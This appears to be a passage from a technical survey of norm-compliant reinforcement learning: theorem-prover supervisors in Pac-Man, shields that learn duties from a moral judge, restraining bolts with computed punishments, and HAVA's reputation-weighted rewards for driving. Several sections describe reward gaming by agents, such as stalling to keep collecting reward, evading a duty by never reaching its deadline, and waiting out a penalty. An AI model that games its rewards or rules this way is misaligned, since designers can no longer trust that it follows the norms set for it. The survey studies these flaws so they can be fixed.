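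On another map, the merchant voluntarily entered one dangerous area when avoiding it would have meant having to pass through two others later. Neufeld presents this as an advantage over the supervisor, which evaluates only the current step. Someone who believes in strict duties would object that the merchant broke a norm he could have obeyed at the time.

The first stage counts the steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm, not how many norms it breaks. If discounting makes little difference, the agent would therefore break five norms in one step rather than one norm in each of two steps. The first stage also gives every norm the same weight, so breaking a minor rule counts as much as breaking a ban on killing. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work, along with adding obligations that have deadlines and letting an urgent task override a norm.

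Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld computed the violation count for every combination of relevant facts and actions beforehand and stored the results in a table. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant's norms and cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 milliseconds to 3.3. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact in the rules, so a robot with hundreds of relevant facts would need some way to leave most of them out.

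### Learning duties from a moral judge

The supervisor applies norms written in advance. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a shield whose rules develop from criticism of the agent's behaviour. In their example, a robot carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

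The robot's moral knowledge consists of reasons, each of which links a fact to a duty:

- if a person is on the bridge, wait;
- if a person is drowning, rescue them.

A reason applies when its fact is true. The robot then checks whether it can act on all the reasons that apply. For each duty, the robot has a list of next moves consistent with that duty, and if no move appears on every list, the duties conflict. For example, if one person is drowning beyond the bridge and another is standing on it, the duty to rescue requires the robot to move down onto the bridge, but the duty to wait allows every move except that one.

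Baum and colleagues resolve such conflicts with a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which identifies sets of reasons that an ideal reasoner could accept together. Each set excludes any reason that contradicts the others in it or a higher-ranking reason that also applies. When the robot has no ranking, it can accept either the reason to wait or the reason to rescue, and it picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. If it picks waiting, the shield removes the move onto the bridge, and the person in the water may drown.

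A moral judge, which may be a person or a program, then tells the robot that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The robot adds this reason if it does not already have it, and ranks it above all the reasons it has just acted on. The next time these two duties conflict, it will go to the rescue, even if that means pushing someone off the bridge. A robot that starts with no moral knowledge can learn both duties in the same way, but people can come to harm while it is learning.

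The method is easy to use because people are used to criticising one another this way. It also lets the robot explain its choice in the same terms. But the update can change more than the judge intended. Suppose the robot was also keeping out of an ambulance's way while it waited at the bridge. After the update, the rescue duty would outrank that duty too, even if the ambulance had nothing to do with the rescue.

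Conflicting criticism is more dangerous. Suppose a second judge sees the robot go to the rescue and says it should have waited. If the robot applied the update literally, each reason would outrank and so defeat the other, and the robot could accept neither. The shield would then permit every action, so neither duty would constrain the robot, even though both judges were conscientious. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and planned to begin with an automatic judge that never contradicts itself.

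The ranking also doesn't change with the number of people on the bridge, so if rescue outranks waiting, it does so for one person or five. Horty's framework has a version in which priorities depend on the circumstances, but this robot uses the version with fixed priorities.

### Why a filter cannot carry out a rescue

Baum and colleagues described the design but did not test it. Dargasz built a prototype in 2025 and changed the design because the two duties differ. Not pushing people is a constraint that the robot can respect while it delivers parcels, whereas rescuing someone is a goal for which it has to interrupt the delivery. A shield that forbids the wrong moves is enough to enforce the constraint, but a rescue also requires the robot to know the way to the person.

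A shield that only looks for violations cannot enforce some duties. Dargasz imagines people who cannot get out of the water but do not drown. The robot ought to pull them out eventually, but it never definitely fails, because it could always do so later. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement, that something good eventually happens, a liveness property. A safety property, by contrast, requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite point.

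When the robot accepts a duty to rescue, the prototype hands control to a separate neural network trained for rescues. Otherwise the delivery network ranks the possible actions, and a post-shield picks the first that seems safe. To recognise unsafe actions, Dargasz trained a contextual bandit as an adversary that tries to find the action most likely to push someone off the bridge. The shield blocks an action if the adversary's estimate for it exceeds 0.8. If the adversary earns 1 for each person pushed, the shield would allow an action with a 70% chance of pushing someone. The shield assumes that at most one action in any state can push someone, and it does not look ahead.

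The rescue network recommends only one move in each state, and the robot treats any other move as a failure to rescue, which can create unnecessary conflicts. For example, an empty second bridge might also lead to the drowning person but take two steps longer. If the network recommends the occupied bridge, the robot registers a conflict between its duties, and its learned ranking allows it to push the person on that bridge into the water. The network's reward discourages this to some extent, because it is given only when nobody is left in the water.

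In initial tests on a small set of bridge environments, Dargasz found that the robot learned the intended ranking from feedback and acted on the duties it derived. The judge was a program with the correct reasons and their ranking already written into it. The tests therefore show that the robot can learn a consistent set of priorities, but not what it would learn from people, who disagree and sometimes change their minds.

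### Whether a shield guarantees ethical conduct

A working shield restricts the agent to permitted actions. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. A shield can guarantee only internal justification unless someone has given it all the right rules.

For the larger maze, Neufeld had to add a rule that eating the orange ghost also counts as eating a person. Without it, the supervisor would have protected the blue ghost but let Pac-Man eat the orange one, and would have produced a formal proof that this broke no rules. In the small maze, Neufeld added a general permission to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agent with punishments. It again ate 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent with no norms.

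Correct rules can still fail if the facts are wrong or incomplete. The combined agent ate only one ghost in the small maze, by accident, when Pac-Man ran into it just as he swallowed the power pellet. The supervisor presumably judged the move by the state before it, when the ghost was not yet scared and the ban did not apply. In the bridge environment, the robot knows that someone is drowning but not how long they have left. With enough time, it could fulfil both duties by letting the person on the bridge finish crossing before it carried out the rescue. Because it cannot tell whether there is enough time, it treats every such case as a dilemma.

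Because the supervisor checks only the current step, it can also leave the agent with no permitted action, as on the footbridge. Neufeld extends the example of the private road by making the street that leads to it one-way. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches the private road, and by then the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. The 2018 shield would have kept the car out of that street, but it needs a model of the road network, and the supervisor was designed to work without one.

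A shielded agent may also not have learned the rules itself, as with the gridworld agents of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas. Training with punishments makes the agent less dependent on the shield. In Neufeld's larger maze, switching off the supervisor that enforced the rules raised the number of ghosts eaten per 1,000 games from 43 to 1,669 for an agent trained only for score, and from 21 to 34 for one trained with punishments. Later methods also change the reward, including normative restraining bolts, which researchers tested on Pac-Man with deep learning in 2026, and HAVA, which combines a shield with a reshaped reward.

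## Normative restraining bolts: penalties triggered by formal rules

Neufeld's theorem prover is slow to run at every training step and cannot express a duty with a deadline. Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien have since developed a lighter method, the normative restraining bolt, which subtracts a punishment from the agent's reward whenever the agent's history matches a logical description of a violation. They adapted it from the restraining bolt, a tool in safe reinforcement learning that instead rewards the agent for following a rule. Both are named after the devices that owners attach to droids in Star Wars to limit what the droids do.

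### How a rule becomes part of the agent's state

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) presented the original bolt in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* to handle rules that depend on what the agent has already done. In one example, a robot serving at a cocktail party earns a reward for each delivery, but it cannot tell guests apart or remember who has received what. The rule is to bring every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. A reward of the form R(s, a) cannot express this, because the robot should not bring a guest a second drink, yet it may be in the same state as when it brought the first.

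The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, the language of the 2018 shields, in a version for episodes that end. A standard algorithm then converts the formula into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with a table of the moves between them. For a single adult guest, five states are enough:

| Current state | If the robot brings a drink | If the robot brings a snack |
|---|---|---|
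| Nothing | Drink only | Snack only |
| Drink only | Failed | Complete |
| Snack only | Complete | Failed |
| Complete | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

If the robot brings a drink and then a snack, the automaton moves from "nothing" to "drink only" to "complete", and the bolt adds a reward r. If the robot brings a second drink instead of the snack, the automaton moves to "failed". No later delivery leads out of that state, so the robot can no longer earn r in that episode.

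At every step the bolt passes the automaton's state q to the agent, which treats the pair (q, s) as its own state. The reward for a step that leads to q′ and s′ is then

R′ = R(s, a, s′) + r if q′ is a state in which the agent has satisfied the rule, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise.

The robot can now learn to fetch a snack whenever q is "drink only". The current state includes everything that matters about the past, so this is an ordinary MDP that any standard algorithm can work on. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the best policy for this larger MDP is also the best for the original task and rule together. With several rules, the number of states can grow quickly, because each environment state is paired with every combination of automaton states.

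The designer can write the rule in terms of facts that the agent cannot observe. In a simulated party with two guests, the robot took about a minute of simulation to converge on a policy that followed the rule against serving alcohol to minors. But it cannot tell a guest's age from its own state or the automaton's before the drink arrives, so it can follow the rule only by learning where the minor sits. It would have to learn this again if the guests changed seats.

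De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule during or after training. Some rules are impossible to follow, and an agent may ignore one it could follow if r is too small compared with the task reward. They do not cover how to choose r, so the designer still has to find the right weight, as with a hand-written penalty.

### Why rewarding compliance prolongs the episode

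The robot can finish serving every guest, and in the tests the episode ended when it did. Most norms have no such end point, and many apply only in certain circumstances. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the car would earn the reward on every step without a pedestrian in sight, and could gain more by driving around than by reaching its destination.

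In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan worked through a case in which no size of reward solves this. The agent is again the travelling merchant. A norm forbids him to cut wood, and he earns r on every step on which he does not break it. He also earns 50 points for each resource he gathers and 100 for each one he delivers to the market. Starting from a dangerous area, with a discount factor of 0.9, he can choose between three policies:

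- obeying, in which he gathers only ore, goes to the market and collects r for ten steps;
- cutting wood, in which he makes the same trip but also takes the wood, and goes without r on that step;
- stalling, in which he tries in vain to escape from the bandits and collects r for 15 steps, until his injuries end the episode and cost him 50 points.

He earns 50 points when he cuts the wood and another 100 six steps later. At the moment he cuts it, these rewards are together worth 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103, so obeying is better than cutting wood only if r is above about 103. But he can collect r for five more steps by stalling, so obeying is better than stalling only if r is below 60.

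This calculation assumes that the merchant loses r only on the step when he cuts the wood. Under the paper's formal definition, an agent that breaks an "always" rule remains in violation for the rest of the episode, so he would lose r on every remaining step too, and any r above about 22 would deter him. The conclusion still holds, though only just. If the merchant can stall for a few steps, fight his way out and then make the trip obediently, this leaves him better off than setting off at once whenever r is above about 21.6.

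Giving the agent a reward of r for every step without a violation has the same effect as giving it r for every step and subtracting r for every violation. Only the reward for every step makes stalling attractive, so the 2024 version drops it and keeps the subtraction. In the example, any punishment above 103 makes obeying the best of the three policies, because stalling now earns nothing and still loses 50 points. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation brings a sanction.

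### Exceptions, deadlines and duties after a violation

The designer of a normative restraining bolt writes a formula for each way of breaking a norm. In the formulas below, ◇ means "at some point", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until":

| Norm | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| Do α whenever β is true | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| After β, do α before the deadline δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
| After β, keep α true until the deadline δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |

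For example, the merchant may have a duty to reach the market before sunset once he has been at home. Here β is being at home, α is being at the market and δ is sunset. The automaton has three states, which we can call "no duty", "duty pending" and "violated". Being at home moves it to "duty pending", and reaching the market moves it back to "no duty". If the sun sets first, it moves to "violated" and the bolt subtracts the punishment. With a punishment of 50, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

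A formula that begins with "at some point" stays true once it has become true, so the automaton would remain in the "violated" state for the rest of the episode. The bolt would then keep penalizing the merchant after he had stopped violating the norm. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, normally to its initial state. If the norm is to keep something true until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state, because the duty still applies and the agent can violate it again.

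An exception works by offsetting the penalty with a reward. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but a second formula gave him 100 points for cutting wood while he carried none. The two cancelled out for the first piece of wood, and he took only one.

Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special mechanism either. In AIhub's driving example, a driver should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and should slow down to leave more room in front if the vehicle behind is closer than that. If one formula combined both duties, the driver would violate it as soon as the vehicle behind came too close, whether or not the driver then slowed down. When each duty has its own formula and punishment, the driver still has a reason to slow down.

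Neufeld and colleagues reused the merchant's two norms about dangerous areas, with punishments of 5 for entering one and 120 for failing to hand over his goods when bandits attack him there. When the map forced him through one dangerous area, he lost 5 points whatever he did next. He would have lost another 120 by fighting, so he gave up his goods. He then avoided the second area, which he could go around. An agent trained with the theorem prover's uniform punishment of −1 had fought the bandits on a similar map. The restraining bolt also doesn't need the prover during training, because the program just looks up each move of the automaton in a table.

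The 2024 punishments are a poor measure of how serious each violation is. The punishment for fighting has to be large because the merchant gains a lot by keeping his goods, and 120 was a value that worked on this map.

### Calculating punishments from a ranking of norms

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replace this trial and error with a calculation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), which won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference. They treat the task and each norm as separate objectives. The reward for a norm is −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each objective.

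A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well on each norm as any policy could. The value of a policy π for norm i is

Vᵢ(π) = −E[ Σ γᵗ · (1 if the agent violates norm i at step t, otherwise 0) ].

Maximising this value is the same as minimising the expected discounted number of violations. It follows that a maximally compliant policy minimises this number for every norm at once, which is the paper's first theorem. Because of the discounting, however, the agent may prefer breaking a norm twice much later to breaking it once now.

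A maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is best for every norm at once. This condition rules out dilemmas such as the fork where the delivery robot must either harm someone or trespass. There, only the long route is best for the norm against harm, and only the short route is best for the norm against trespassing.

For such cases, the designer ranks the norms lexicographically and places them all above the task. A policy that respects the ranking always exists. To find punishments that make the agent learn such a policy, Neufeld and colleagues use convex hull value iteration followed by linear programming, as in the ethical environments. They look for the smallest total punishment that makes the policy optimal, and they prove that every optimal policy under these punishments respects the ranking. Nobody has to write the ethical reward by hand, because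 the formulas determine when the agent is punished.

In the first test, the merchant's highest duty was to reach the market before sunset, and his second was to stay out of dangerous areas. He could reach the market only through a dangerous area. When only the ban on dangerous areas applied, he circled near his home until the episode ended. When both norms applied, he went through the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although he could have gathered more resources by going through it.

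The calculated punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline norm ranked higher. Presumably the deadline norm needs a smaller punishment because the merchant already earns points for bringing goods to the market. The designer would have to recalculate the punishments if the environment changed, for instance if the goods became worthless, as with the car whose safety weight was lower than its comfort weight.

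In the second test, the team returned to the norms about entering dangerous areas and handing over the goods. The smallest sufficient punishments were 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 they had set by hand in 2024.

The calculation takes a lot of time and memory even on small maps. Finding punishments for two norms in the first test took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The calculation also requires a model of the environment, although the merchant can learn without one.

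### Suspending a norm without retraining

Because each norm has its own Q-values, the designer can suspend a norm by leaving its values out when the agent chooses an action. The designer may then need to rerun the linear programme to adjust the punishments for the remaining norms, but not the much slower hull computation. In the third test, a norm banned the merchant from cutting wood, but after 15 steps a new permission allowed him to cut wood when he carried none. He passed the first tree, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

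This was a fairly easy change, because the merchant could use the permission as soon as he stood next to a tree. Other changes may be harder to make this way. The Q-values estimate the return the agent will get if it keeps following the policy it learned under the original norms. Suppose the designer suspends the ban on dangerous areas, and valuable ore lies several steps beyond one. The values for walking towards that area still reflect a policy of turning away before entering it, so the merchant may never set off. More training would correct these values.

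Even a ranking that the designer can update may not cover every case where breaking a norm would be right. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, adds a version that treats norms as arising from human values and lets the agent break a norm when those values justify it.

### When strict priority keeps a car in the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler criticise strict ranking itself in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They imagine a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car cannot collide with anything in the garage, but driving always carries some risk. Strict ranking would keep the car parked even if only one trip in a million ended in a collision and a lower-ranked norm required it to take an injured person to hospital. The calculated punishments would make this worse, because they would be large enough to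 enforce this ranking.

The car needs some tolerance for risk. One older way to provide it is thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a ranking method that Neufeld drew on in 2022, in which the agent turns to lower objectives once a higher one reaches a set level. The 2026 team instead chose to score whole policies. Their score for a policy is

ζ = (average task score ÷ highest possible task score) + Σ b^w(i) · cᵢ

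Here cᵢ measures compliance with norm i, from 0 if the agent breaks the norm as often as possible to 1 if it never does. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The number b, which is at least 1, sets how much more each rank counts than the one below. As b grows, the ordering approaches strict priority.

The team used b = 10. With two norms of ranks 2 and 1, compliance with the higher norm then counts 100 times as much as the task score, and compliance with the lower norm counts 10 times as much. Losing one percentage point of compliance with the higher norm is as bad as losing ten points on the lower one, or as dropping from the highest possible task score to zero.

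Choosing b means choosing how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the car's only norm is to avoid collisions, with a rank of 1, and completing the trip earns the full task score of 1. A parked car scores b, while a car that crashes on a fraction p of its trips scores 1 + b(1 − p). Driving therefore scores higher whenever p is below 1/b. A designer who sets b = 10 would rank a car that crashes on 9% of its trips above one that stays parked. A real car would need a far larger b, and someone would have to justify the value chosen.

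### Searching for punishments by trial

The agent trains on the task reward minus the punishments. The designer uses the score ζ only to compare agents trained with different punishments. For each set of norms, the team ran 100 trials with punishments between 50 and 5,000. In each trial they measured the average behaviour of five trained agents over 1,000 games each, and an optimisation program used the results to choose the next punishments. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core, so a full search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours, but the work can be split across cores. The search requires no model of the environment.

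The guarantees of the 2025 method no longer apply. The search may miss the best punishments, and a neural network may not learn the best policy for those the search finds. The ordering is also designed to allow some extra violations of a high-ranked norm in return for gains elsewhere. On the merchant's small map, the search found different punishments from the exact calculation but led to the same policy.

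### Pac-Man under conflicting norms

The main tests used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 squares with two ghosts, two power pellets and 55 food pellets. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a game. The maximum score is 1,795, or 995 without the points for eating ghosts.

The team trained agents with two deep-learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The networks took 83 features of the game and the current state of each automaton as input.

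Some of the norms had appeared in earlier work, such as a ban on eating ghosts and a permission to eat the blue one. The new "hungry" norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. It conflicts with the ban and outranks it. The ideal agent under both norms eats one ghost early and no others. With the permission added, the agent can satisfy both norms by eating a blue ghost.

The table shows averages over 20 separately trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games:

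| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Games violating "hungry" | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | – | – |
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | – | – |
| Ban | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | – | 0.009 |
| Ban | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | – | 0.005 |
| Ban, blue permitted | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | – | 0.053 |
| Ban, blue permitted | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | – | 0.024 |
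| Hungry | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | 12.1% | – |
| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | 5.6% | – |
| Hungry and ban | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 40.6% | 0.093 |
| Hungry and ban | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 3.6% | 1.032 |

Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The ban reduced this to less than one ghost per hundred games, and the agents won more often. Their scores fell, almost entirely because they earned fewer ghost bonuses. At 0.005 ghosts per game, the PPO agents would still eat about 50 ghosts in 10,000 games.

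The PPO agents handled the conflict between the norms well. They ate about one ghost per game, as the ranking requires, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games. The DQN agents won fewer than a fifth of their games, and their results expose a loophole in the "hungry" norm. They ate a ghost in about 9% of games and violated "hungry" in about 41%, with very little overlap. In roughly half of their games, they must therefore have done neither, which is possible only if the game ended before they reached the norm's deadline of 100 points. An agent that dies early or stops collecting food never reaches that deadline, so it isn't punished. Punishing violations removes the reward for stalling, but an agent can still avoid a duty by delaying its deadline when that deadline depends on the agent's actions.

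The team also added a contrary-to-duty obligation that Pac-Man must stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The PPO agents broke this rule an average of 0.003 times per game, and the DQN agents never broke it.

The PPO agents had more trouble using permissions than the DQN agents. When Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts, the DQN agents ate 1.9 of them per game and the PPO agents only 0.7, which explains most of the difference in their scores. The team suspects that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. Neufeld's 2022 agent failed to use the same permission for a similar reason.

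With "hungry", the ban and the permission together, the choice of punishments made a large difference. Under one set, the DQN agents violated "hungry" in 17.3% of games and ate 0.206 forbidden ghosts per game. Under another, those figures fell to 7.8% and 0.052, while the average score dropped by only 41 points.

The same combination of norms shows a drawback of strict priority. The team recalculated which punishments the search would have selected under other values of b. Larger values improved compliance with "hungry" only slightly, while the agents ate considerably more forbidden ghosts. This supports the looser ordering for a game, where one more violation of the top norm does little damage. The looser ordering would be harder to accept if the top norm protected people from injury.

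### Other methods and image input

Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with published figures for two other methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL. Both use logic programs to plan corrections to an agent's behaviour, and both need an abstract model of the game. Under the full ban, these methods had 0.19 and 0.06 violations per game, more than either DQN or PPO with restraining bolts. With blue ghosts permitted, the DQN agents had the highest score but more violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL (0.053 per game against 0.03). The restraining-bolt agents also used more training data, although each training step was faster.

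In another test, DQN agents learned from images of the game instead of prepared features. They obeyed the full ban on eating ghosts almost perfectly, with 0.0009 violations per game. When blue ghosts were permitted, they ate 0.1 forbidden ghosts per game, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Training failed when "hungry" conflicted with the ban. Agents are punished for not eating a ghost only when the score reaches 100, long after they could have eaten one, and they did not learn to connect the two.

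Even these agents did not have to recognise violations from the images. A separate labelling function signalled to the automata when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost and what colour the ghost was. A robot in the street would need cameras and software to detect such facts, and their errors would lead to penalties for violations that had not happened and to missed violations.

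## HAVA: a shield for laws and a reputation-weighted reward for social norms

The designer of a restraining bolt has to write a formula for every norm. That is feasible for a speed limit, but nobody has written down how hard a driver may accelerate at a junction before others find it aggressive. *HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore handles laws and customs differently. It uses a shield to enforce written safety and legal norms, while the agent learns social norms from records of human behaviour. The agent may break social norms, but it then loses part of its reward until it has behaved well for a while.

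### Permitted actions and customary actions

The method has two components, each of which maps a state s to a set of actions:

- RB(s), the rule-based component, contains the actions that the written norms permit;
- DD(s), the data-driven component, contains the actions that people in the data prefer.

The designer can build the component for laws from logical rules and the component for social norms from a neural network. Varys and colleagues say that earlier hybrid methods required the designer to express both kinds of norm in the same framework.

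If the agent chooses an action outside RB(s), the shield carries out the closest permitted action instead. For example, a car that chooses 57 km/h where the limit is 50 drives at 50. When the forbidden action is a choice like turning left, it is less clear which permitted action is closest, so the designer would have to define a distance between actions.

The agent also loses reward when it attempts a forbidden action, which gives it a reason to stop trying. It might therefore depend less on the shield than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's gridworld agents do, but Varys and colleagues did not test their trained agent with the shield switched off.

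### How reputation changes the reward

The agent has a reputation w between 0 and 1, which the method updates at every step:

1. Measure the distance d from the chosen action to the nearest action in each set, and convert it into an alignment score, max((τ − d)/τ, 0). The tolerance τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero.
2. Take the lower of the two scores and call it δ.
3. Set the new reputation to w′ = min( w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ ), where α is the forgiveness rate.
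4. Multiply the task reward by w′ if it is positive, and by 2 − w′ if it is negative.

Suppose τ is 1 km/h, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and drivers in the data travel at 45 to 52 km/h. A car with a reputation of 1 chooses 50.4 km/h. It scores 0.6 for the law and 1 for social norms, so its reputation falls to 0.6, while the shield holds its actual speed at 50 km/h. A reward of 10 becomes 6, and a reward of −1 becomes −1.4.

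Reputation recovers slowly at first and then faster. With α at 10, a reputation of 0 rises to 0.001, 0.012, 0.134 and 1 over four steps without a violation. A lower α slows recovery, which takes 15 steps at 0.5 and 45 at 0.1. Because the reward depends on past behaviour, the agent's state includes its reputation, just as a restraining bolt passes its automaton's state to the agent.

The designer doesn't have to set a penalty in units of task reward. If the delivery robot's short route broke a custom instead of harming someone, a reputation of 0 would reduce that route's reward from 10 to 0, and the robot would prefer the long route, which earns 6. It would do the same if the short route earned 10,000, whereas a designer using a fixed penalty would have to set a larger one.

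But a low reputation affects only the rewards that arrive before it recovers. A robot that tramples a flower bed early in its trip and delivers the parcel much later gets the full reward. The designer therefore has to fit α to the timing of the task rewards. A reputation of 0 also cannot fall lower, so a second violation straight after the first delays recovery by only one step.

### Three routes past a lawn

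Varys and colleagues illustrate the role of α on a grid of 49 squares, nine of them lawn. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The written norms keep it on the grid, and a social norm requires it to stay off the lawn. Any violation reduces its reputation to 0.

They calculated the returns of three routes. The most offending one reaches the goal in six moves, the first two of them on the lawn. With α at 10, its rewards are about −2, −2, −2, −1.99, −1.87 and 100, because its reputation has just recovered when it reaches the goal. With α at 5, its reputation at the goal is only 0.26, so it receives 26 instead of 100. The discounted returns are as follows:

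| α | Steps to full recovery | Most offending route | Milder offender | Compliant route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

The most offending route is the best of the three at α = 10, the milder offender at 5, and the compliant route at 1.2. The milder offender's returns imply that it has eight moves left after its last lawn square, which is just enough for a full recovery at 1.6 but not at 1.2. A route's loss therefore depends heavily on when it crosses the lawn, and a route that crossed a single lawn square just before the goal would lose nearly all of the 100.

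The compliant route earns 67 whatever α is. Varys and colleagues suggest lowering α only until that route is the best, and they conclude that it is optimal at 1.2 and below. They overlook that an agent could cross the lawn and then step back and forth between the last two squares before the goal, neither of them lawn, until its reputation had recovered. With α at 5, one step back and one forward would be enough, and the most offending route would return about 81, more than either alternative. With α at 1.2, the agent would need six extra moves but would still earn about 70, compared with 67 for the compliant route.

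Slower forgiveness makes waiting not worthwhile, with a return of only about 55 at α = 0.5. The travelling merchant's stalling was a similar problem. Comparing a few routes by hand can miss such behaviour, so a designer would do better to train an agent and watch what it does.

### A simulated junction

The main test uses SUMO, a traffic simulator. A car approaches a busy junction from the west and has to leave to the east, while a vehicle going from north to south has priority. Crossing takes about 22 seconds, and the agent chooses a speed 220 times in that period. It earns 10 plus the average of its last three speeds for every two metres it covers, and −1 on all remaining steps. So the reward favours breaking any norm that slows the car down.

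Varys and colleagues used SUMO's Krauss model for the shield. In this model, vehicles go as fast as they can without causing an accident. If the agent chooses a dangerous speed, the simulator applies the closest safe one. They added the speed limit of 50 km/h by hand. The shield has the simulator's exact information about the other vehicles, which a real car would lack.

The social norms concern acceleration and braking. The "human" data came from simulated people, as in Wu and Lin's tests of ethics shaping. Varys and colleagues generated drivers with different top speeds and accelerations, some of whom occasionally exceeded the limit, and trained a model to predict the lowest and highest customary speeds. They set τ to 1 km/h because they thought human drivers would accept a deviation of that size.

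The agent learned by deep Q-learning over about 35,000 episodes, choosing among five ways to accelerate, five ways to slow down, and keeping its speed. The two ablations, versions with one component removed, used the same values of α. The p-values are for α = 0.1:

| Driver | Time steps to cross | p-value against human data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | – |
| HAVA, α = 10 or 0.5 | about 200 | – |
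| HAVA, α = 0.1 | about 225 | 0.42 |
| Rules only | about 150 | 3.3 × 10⁻²³⁹ |
| Data only | about 160 | 1.2 × 10⁻³²¹ |

The p-values come from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have the same distribution. Where law and custom are compatible, Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if its behaviour does not differ significantly from the human data (p > 0.05). That standard is easier to meet with less data, because differences are harder to detect in a small sample. Here there was enough data to distinguish both ablations from the human drivers, so HAVA's result is fairly convincing. Its car deviated from the learned norms by 0.8 km/h on average, with a median of 0. However, around step 75 of one plotted run, it broke the social norms by more than the tolerance and its reputation fell to 0.

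With rules only, the car obeyed the speed limit and the priority rules but accelerated abruptly to avoid stopping and waiting. This was safe by SUMO's criteria and no written norm in the test forbade it, but a passenger or another driver might consider it unsafe.

With data only, the car pulled away much as the simulated people did, and it also copied their speeding. It slowed down near the junction but then drove through without giving way. Varys and colleagues had switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for this version. They attribute the result to the agent being unable to tell mandatory norms from optional ones. However, the human drivers stopped at the junction, so driving through presumably broke the learned norms too, and the agent did it because crossing early earned more despite the lost reputation. A lower α might have prevented this, but with the shield,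 nobody has to find an α low enough to stop the car from endangering people.

Other evidence suggests that rewards alone may not be enough for mandatory norms. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes training a driving model on rules from the UK Highway Code. One rule required the model to slow down as a precaution around more vulnerable road users. Under two of the training algorithms, violations of this rule levelled off at 10 to 35%, with frequent spikes. Yet most reinforcement learning systems for driving have no explicit component that checks traffic rules, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

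The case for learning customs from data is weaker. Varys and colleagues assume that social norms are too numerous and changeable to write by hand, but they did not compare HAVA with an agent that had a hand-written social reward. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes such an agent in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Its designers added reward terms for three principles, including predictability, and the agent did better than one with only the task reward. A few general principles may therefore be enough in some settings.

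### When law and custom disagree

If no customary action is legal, the shield makes the car obey the law, but the reward still penalises it for departing from custom. Suppose everyone in the data drives at 57 to 63 km/h where the limit is 50. Every legal speed is at least 7 km/h from the customary range, so with a tolerance of 1 km/h the car's reputation drops to 0. It loses all positive rewards on that road and, with α at 0.1, needs another 45 clean steps to recover afterwards. An agent that could choose its route would learn to avoid roads where other people speed. On the road itself, only the shield would keep it within the limit, because choosing an illegal speed would leave it with the same reputation as choosing a legal one.

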